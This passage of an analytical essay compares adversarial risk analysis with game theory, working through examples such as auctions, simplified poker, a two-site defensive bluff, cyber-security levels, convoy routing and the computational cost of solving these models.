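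The game-theoretic solution is the safe route when each of the attacker's values and beliefs has a single estimate. Ríos Insua, Ruggeri and colleagues then replaced most of the estimates with ranges, drew 1,000 sets of values from the ranges and solved the game for each set. The dangerous route with protection was best in 45 per cent of cases, the safe route in 31 per cent and the dangerous route without protection in 24 per cent. Using ARA, they treated all values in the ranges as equally likely and estimated the chance of an attack at 41 per cent with protection and 76 per cent without. The best choice was then the dangerous route with protection, and it remained so in all 100 tests with differently shaped distributions.

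The game-theory solution faced a harder test than ARA did, so ARA's win is less clear than it looks. Each of the 1,000 game-theory trials fixed the attacker's values at a single point anywhere in the ranges, whereas each of the 100 ARA trials still spread the defender's belief across the same full ranges and changed only how evenly she spread it.

The protected route has a higher expected utility than the safe one as long as the chance of an attack on it is below about 62 per cent. ARA's forecast of 41 per cent leaves some room for error. But an organisation that believed the original single estimates would be certain of an attack and should take the safe route.

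Ríos Insua, Ruggeri and colleagues recommend solving the game first, using its solution if it is stable, and turning to ARA only if it isn't. If ARA's solution is also unstable, they suggest gathering more information and, failing that, choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the loss from not having chosen the best option.

Daphne could use this last criterion. If she considers only the rule of thumb and the noninformative model, a bid of about 41 leaves her at most about 9.5 worse off than the best bid would. She has to decide which models to consider, but not how likely each one is.

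### Several models of the opponent

Daphne's choice between the two models is a case of concept uncertainty, which means not knowing what rule the opponent uses to decide. *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Banks and Rios, 2016) allows for opponents who act at random, seek a Nash equilibrium, use level-k thinking or follow other rules. The analyst makes a forecast for each kind of opponent and averages the forecasts, weighting each by the probability that the opponent is of that kind. As the opponent acts, she raises the weights of the models that predicted his actions well.

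If Daphne thinks there is more than about one chance in six that the noninformative model is right, her best bid jumps from about 31 to about 41. She may find it easier to decide whether the chance is that high than to refine her estimate of what Apollo thinks she believes.

Learning could also be quick. Apollo bids more than 33 in well under 1 per cent of auctions if the rule of thumb is right, and in 94 per cent if the noninformative model is right, so one of his bids in a similar auction would be strong evidence for one or the other. Without such a record, the analyst has to judge the weights as well, and each additional model needs its own assessments. Updating also cannot reveal a rule that the analyst left off the list.

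*Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) uses a mixture of this kind for a convoy crossing a city during an insurgency. The traveller doesn't know the payoffs and costs along the way, or what type of opponent is trying to lower her returns. A designed experiment showed an advantage from using ARA. The model assumes that the opponent knows all the payoffs and costs. The paper suggests that the traveller could use a mirror equilibrium if the opponent also had to learn them.

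### Mirror equilibrium

In a mirror equilibrium, the supported party solves the equilibrium problem that she thinks her opponent is solving, using her own beliefs about his beliefs. Bonnie needs one distribution for what the book is worth to Clyde and another for what he thinks it is worth to her. From these she works out two bidding rules, each the best reply to the other. She uses Clyde's rule to forecast his bid, then chooses her own bid knowing what the book is worth to her. She doesn't need a rule of thumb or a stopping level.

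With two bidders, these are the same equations that give the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. *Auctions* changes only their interpretation, treating the distributions as Bonnie's private beliefs instead of common knowledge. Bonnie makes fewer judgements by using the same two distributions at every level of reasoning, but she then in effect assumes that Clyde knows what she believes about his value, and that he thinks she knows what he believes about hers. She therefore still assumes common knowledge when she models how Clyde thinks, even though she no longer treats it as a fact about both bidders.

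With three bidders, the mirror equilibrium can represent beliefs that the standard equilibrium excludes, such as Bonnie's belief that Alvin and Clyde disagree about what the book is worth to her. But the number of distributions she needs rises from two to fourteen. She needs one for the book's value to each rival and six for each rival's beliefs, including what he thinks the others believe.

Wang proves that a mirror equilibrium exists in a related problem, in which a convoy chooses a route and an attacker chooses where to place bombs. His smallest example has two roads, and the attacker can bomb one of them. The probability of an attack on the first road is 30.0 per cent in the mirror equilibrium, 30.1 per cent in the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, averaged over the attacker's possible types, and 30.2 per cent in the Nash equilibrium of the game with average payoffs. Wang presents the example to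 show that the methods differ, but these differences would matter little to a convoy commander.

### When a wrong guess is cheap

Simple gambling games are a more favourable case for ARA. Banks, Petralia and Wang (2011), in *Adversarial risk analysis: Borel games*, compared ARA with minimax, which guards against the worst an opponent can do. They concluded that ARA is easier to compute, accounts for unequal information, matches human behaviour better and reduces to earlier solutions in appropriate circumstances. The journal published the paper with comments by Joseph Kadane and Nicholas Polson and a rejoinder by Banks, Petralia and Wang. ARA builds on Kadane's work with Larkey, and he titled his comment *What's new, what isn't?*

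Wang's thesis works through the basic game, a simplified form of poker. Bart and Lisa each put in one unit and privately draw a number between 0 and 1. Bart either folds or bets a fixed amount. If he bets, Lisa either folds or matches the bet. If she matches it, the higher number wins.

With a bet of 2, Lisa's minimax strategy is to call when her number is above one half. Bart always bets when his number is above one half and bluffs half the time when it is below. He loses 0.25 a game on average because he has to act first.

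If Bart thinks Lisa is reckless and calls every time, under ARA he should bet only when his number is above one third. If he is right, he gains 0.33 a game. If she plays the minimax strategy, he still loses only 0.25, so the wrong guess does not increase his loss. If she discovers his rule and makes the best reply to it, he loses about 0.26. Bart therefore risks little by acting on a doubtful judgement about Lisa, whereas Daphne can lose almost everything by trusting her own judgement.

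Bart runs a greater risk when he correctly believes that Lisa plays minimax. With a number below one half, he then expects to lose one unit whether he bets or folds, so ARA gives him no reason to bluff. If he never bluffs and Lisa finds out, she can respond by calling only when her number is above two thirds, which raises his average loss from 0.25 to 0.33 a game.

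## The two-site example, the link to Bayesian games, and computation

Bart gives up a guaranteed limit on his losses when he acts on his opinion of Lisa. The Defender faces a similar choice in another example from Rios and Rios Insua. She protects two sites and can mislead the Attacker about which is weaker.

### A bluff with two sites

The Defender has secretly split her resources equally between two sites and can move some of them from one site to the other. The Attacker sees how much she moves but doesn't know the original split. He then attacks one site with everything he has, and the chance that the attack fails equals the share of the Defender's resources at that site. Each player cares only about whether the attack succeeds, which he wants and she doesn't.

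Suppose she moves a share d from Site 1 to Site 2, and let q be the probability that he attacks Site 2. Her chance of stopping the attack is

(0.5 − d) × (1 − q) + (0.5 + d) × q = 0.5 + d × (2q − 1).

Moving resources therefore gains her d if he attacks Site 2 and loses her d if he attacks Site 1.

She believes he expects Site 1 to have started with 50 to 80 per cent of the resources, which inclines him to attack Site 2. She also thinks he will use her move to revise his estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. To do this he must judge how likely she would be to make the move under each possible starting split, which requires a model of her reasoning, so the regress begins again. She ends it by assuming that, in his model of her, she expects him to follow a rule of thumb. He would subtract the move from his first estimate and attack whichever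 site then looks weaker, without learning anything from the move.

Rios and Rios Insua simulated the problem and found that she should move 15 per cent of her resources, leaving 35 per cent at Site 1 and 65 per cent at Site 2. She then gives an attack on Site 1 a probability of 0.06 and an attack on Site 2 a probability of 0.94. Her chance of stopping the attack is

0.06 × 0.35 + 0.94 × 0.65 = 0.63.

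Most of the gain comes from what the Attacker infers from the move. When he sees resources leave Site 1, he concludes that it had plenty to spare. If he only subtracted the 15 per cent from his first estimate, he would be equally likely to attack either site, and her chance would be 0.5. Her best move would then be 7.5 per cent, for a chance of about 0.54. Rios and Rios Insua report that if she moves much more than 15 per cent, the forecast probability of an attack on Site 1 rises sharply, because he starts to think that Site 1 is the weaker. Their recommendation is therefore close to the point where the bluff fails.

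If the defender leaves the split equal, she stops the attack with probability 0.5 whatever the attacker does. He can hold her to 0.5 by choosing a site with a coin toss, so neither can force a better result, and in equilibrium each succeeds with probability 0.5. The ARA choice gives her a 0.63 chance of stopping the attack according to her own beliefs, but only 0.35 if he attacks Site 1.

Risk aversion is no reason to prefer the guarantee here, because there are only two outcomes and anyone who maximises expected utility wants the higher overall chance of the good one. Any argument for the equal split must therefore rest on doubt about the forecast. Suppose the Defender fears that the true split will leak, in which case the Attacker will certainly choose Site 1. She should still move the 15 per cent unless she puts the chance of a leak above about 47 per cent. She may reasonably have other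 doubts, since the figure of 0.94 depends on her beliefs about the Attacker's first estimate, how he learns and how he thinks she reasons.

### When ARA and Bayesian game theory agree

Banks and colleagues show that ARA and Harsanyi's theory give the same advice in a simpler game. The Attacker again sees the defence before he acts, but only his utilities and probabilities are private.

Let t be the Attacker's type and π(t) the probability that the Defender gives it. Each type has a best attack against each defence, a*(d, t). In the Bayesian game, she chooses the defence that maximises

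Σ_t U(d, a*(d, t)) × π(t).

In ARA, she maximises

Σ_a U(d, a) × p(a | d),

where p(a | d) is her forecast of attack a once he has seen defence d. The forecast is again the share of simulated draws in which a comes out best. Each draw of his utilities and probabilities amounts to a type, so p(a | d) is the total probability of all the types whose best reply to d is a. If she groups the terms of the first sum by attack, she gets the second sum. The two methods therefore choose the same defence.

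The inspection game becomes a case of this kind if the firm can announce an inspection rate and keep to it. Suppose the worker's cost of effort, g, is equally likely to be 2 or 3. He works if the rate is above one half when g is 2, and above three quarters when g is 3. The firm picks a rate just above three quarters, where its expected payoff is about 5.25, because any lower rate gives it less than 2. These figures are the same whether the firm averages its payoff over the two types of worker or over the worker's two actions, working and shirking.

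The common prior makes no difference in this game, because the worker has seen the inspection rate and doesn't need to forecast it. Banks and colleagues say that the underlying principles still differ, and that ARA gives analysts a formal way to specify the types and the prior. In this setting, ARA is more a way to specify a Bayesian game than an alternative to it. Sequential games like this one are common in practice. Wang and Neil (2021), in *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples*, follow Joshi and colleagues in arguing that most real cybersecurity problems are sequential, since organisations usually put their defences in place first.

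ARA and the Bayes-Nash equilibrium can give different answers when both sides move at once, because the worker has to guess the inspection rate and the firm has to forecast his guess. In equilibrium, the firm inspects three times in four. But if the firm believes that the worker expects an inspection 60 per cent of the time, it predicts that he will work if g is 2 and shirk if g is 3. It therefore puts the chance of shirking at one half, and its best choice under ARA is to inspect every time. The proof doesn't cover the two-site game either. That game is sequential, but the Defender has a secret and the Attacker's reply depends on his beliefs about it.

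Van Binsbergen and Marx reach a similar division by a different method. They represent a two-player game as two decision trees, one for each player, with each player's choice appearing as a chance event in the other's tree. They show that when a follower sees the leader's choice and has a single best reply to each option, any equilibrium in definite choices matches a pair of solved trees. The same is true of simultaneous games that have an equilibrium in definite choices. No pair of trees with definite choices matches an equilibrium in which players randomise, but a matching pair exists if the analyst allows randomising.

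The results for simultaneous games are weaker than those for sequential ones. In a sequential game, the analyst can work backwards from the follower's replies. For simultaneous games, the proofs start from a known equilibrium and copy its probabilities into the trees. An analyst who doesn't know the equilibrium must solve one tree, put the answer into the other and repeat until the two agree, which may never happen. ARA doesn't require them to agree, so its forecasts can be self-defeating.

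ARA keeps some of game theory's standards of rationality. Banks and colleagues show that if the Defender gives every attack some probability, ARA never recommends a defence when another does at least as well against every attack and better against at least one. She can also rule out an attack if, whatever she does, the most it could be worth to the Attacker is less than the least another attack could be worth. This is another partial answer to Harsanyi, because she uses the Attacker's rationality without knowing his exact utilities.

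### The cost of simulating an opponent

For all but small problems, the forecast requires a great deal of computing. For every defence, the computer draws J sets of values for the Attacker. For every set, it tries each attack and estimates its worth to him from Q simulated outcomes. It then uses P simulated attacks and outcomes to value the defence. Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games*, put the total number of samples at

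D × [J × (A × Q + 2) + 2P],

where D and A are the numbers of defences and attacks. One of their cases has 40 levels of protection for a website and 31 possible lengths of attack. With 1,000 draws at each stage, it would take more than 1.2 billion samples.

Their alternative is augmented probability simulation (APS), which Ríos Insua introduced with Concha Bielza and Peter Müller in 1999 for problems with a single decision-maker. APS treats the decision as a random quantity and samples better decisions more often.

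1. The computer starts with some defence and a simulated outcome, which gives her a utility u.
2. It proposes another defence at random.
3. It draws one set of utilities and probabilities for the Attacker and finds his best attack against the proposed defence.
4. It simulates the outcome of that attack, which gives her a utility u′.
5. If u′ is at least as high as u, it switches to the proposed defence. Otherwise, it switches with probability u′/u.
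6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 many times, discards the early rounds and recommends the defence that appears most often.

In step 3, the computer finds the Attacker's best attack by running the same kind of search over his options. The method requires all utilities to be positive. In the long run, the share of rounds spent on each defence is proportional to its expected utility, so the most frequent defence is the best.

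But if two defences are worth 50 and 49, the better one appears in only 50.5 per cent of rounds, and chance can easily hide the difference. Ekin and colleagues therefore simulate several outcomes per round and multiply the utility ratios. With 100 outcomes per round, the better defence appears about 88 per cent of the time.

With N rounds for the Defender and M for each of the Attacker's problems, APS needs N × (2M + 5) + 2M + 4 samples. This formula does not include the numbers of defences and attacks, but a search through more options may need more rounds to find the best one.

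Ekin and colleagues timed both methods on a game where each side decides what proportion of its resources to commit to a server. They increased the number of samples until 90 per cent of repeated runs found the right answer.

| Precision | Options for each side | Monte Carlo | APS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.007 seconds | 0.240 seconds |
| 0.01 | 101 | 13.479 seconds | 2.461 seconds |

Monte Carlo, the ordinary simulation method, is faster than APS on the small problem and slower on the large one. Its running time rises about 1,900-fold between the two (the paper's text gives 200-fold, but its timings imply the larger figure), while APS's rises tenfold. At a precision of 0.001, Monte Carlo did not produce a stable answer even with 10 million samples for the Defender's problem and 100,000 for the Attacker's. The test used a game in which the Defender knows the Attacker's utilities and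 probabilities, so it left out the extra layer of uncertainty that makes ARA computationally demanding.

### Is the ARA defence more robust?

Ekin and colleagues also compared how well the two kinds of advice perform when the Defender is wrong about the Attacker. In their example, an organisation worth €7 million chooses among ten levels of computer security, from 0 to 9, each costing €50,000 more than the one below. Attacks succeed 5 per cent of the time at level 8 and 1 per cent of the time at level 9. Under Ekin and colleagues' single best estimates, the Attacker would attack at any level up to 7 but not at level 8. Game theory therefore recommends level 8, the cheapest level that deters him.

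They then varied his taste for risk and his estimates of success 10,000 times. Level 8 was the best choice in only 25 per cent of cases, level 9 in 42 per cent and level 7 in 16 per cent. In the worst case, choosing level 8 lost the organisation 42.5 per cent of the best achievable expected utility. Under ARA, which used distributions for the same quantities, level 9 was the best choice, and it remained so after they raised the variances of the distributions for his chances of success more than 50-fold.

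ARA does better here mainly because, as in Daphne's auction, one mistake costs far more than the other. Choosing level 9 when level 8 would have deterred the Attacker wastes €50,000. Choosing level 8 when it does not deter him leaves a one-in-twenty chance of losing the whole business. If level 9 would deter him, level 8 is the better choice only when the organisation is about 97 per cent sure that level 8 would deter him too. A single best estimate leaves out this doubt. A Bayesian game with the same distributions would include it and, since the Attacker sees the defence first, would also recommend level 9. The example therefore supports taking account of uncertainty about the Attacker, which ARA and Bayesian game theory both do.

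### Larger problems

Computation becomes harder still when each side divides its resources among several targets. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, used a version of the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders allocate forces to battlefields. In this version, the first commander doesn't know how much the second values each battlefield, and the second sees her allocation before choosing his own. Both allocate their forces in steps of 10 per cent.

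El-Amine's algorithm first tests every allocation with a few samples, then takes more samples of those that look promising or whose values are still uncertain. It uses the same method to find the opponent's reply. It repeats the whole search until there is 95 per cent confidence that the allocation it has returned most often is the one it is most likely to return. El-Amine compared it with an exact method that relied on convenient expected-utility formulas, which most real problems lack.

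| Battlefields | Allocations for each side | Calculations without the formulas | Exact method with the formulas | El-Amine's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 1.2 million | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 3 | 66 | 4.4 billion | 9 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 4 | 286 | 8.2 trillion | 10 hours | 4.7 hours |
| 5 | 1,001 | 10 quadrillion | 43 days | 44 hours |

The algorithm found the best allocation in all four cases and in 102 further runs with four battlefields. In another 144 runs with different inputs, its choice always had at least 95 per cent of the best allocation's value. With four battlefields, a search method that Banks, Ríos and Ríos Insua had used for a railway company took 56 hours, whereas El-Amine's algorithm averages about five hours. But each of the last two battlefields added increases the running time of El-Amine's algorithm roughly tenfold. El-Amine did not test it against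 APS, but suggests using the 1999 version of APS to find promising regions before the detailed search.

Wang and Neil replace simulation with Bayesian networks, which represent the links between uncertain quantities as a diagram and calculate probabilities from it. They mainly want to let a defender revise her forecasts as she observes attacks, which they say the usual simulations cannot do.

### Testing the value of an opponent model

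These studies measure how quickly and accurately a computer can solve an ARA model. The convoy experiment in *Adversarial Graph Traversal* tests whether modelling the opponent improves the result. The traveller moves around a grid of 36 junctions, incurring a cost for each road and collecting a payoff the first time she reaches each junction. At every turn, her opponent cuts the payoff at one neighbouring junction by 30 per cent. A nonstrategic opponent picks the junction worth most to the traveller, while a strategic one expects her to avoid it and usually picks the second best.

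The experiment used 100 sets of costs and payoffs and varied four things:

- whether there was no opponent, a nonstrategic one or a strategic one
- whether the traveller allowed for an opponent
- whether her estimates of the costs and payoffs were accurate, 10 per cent too low or 10 per cent too high
- which of three methods she used to search for a route

Combining these in every way gave 5,400 runs. A traveller who allowed for an opponent first treated the two kinds as equally likely, then revised those probabilities as she saw her payoffs.

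She earned about 70 on average without an opponent and between 30 and 40 with one. Modelling an opponent raised her reward by nearly 5 points when he existed and lowered it by nearly 5 when he didn't. The model therefore recovered only a small part of the reward she lost to him, and it was worth using only if she thought there was at least about a 50 per cent chance that he existed. Errors of 10 per cent in her estimates made almost no difference when she had an opponent.

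The conditions favoured ARA, since the real opponent was always one of the two kinds the traveller had considered. The experiment also compared her only with a traveller who ignored the opponent, not one who followed an equilibrium strategy. It shows that a roughly correct model of an opponent is better than none, which a game theorist would also expect.
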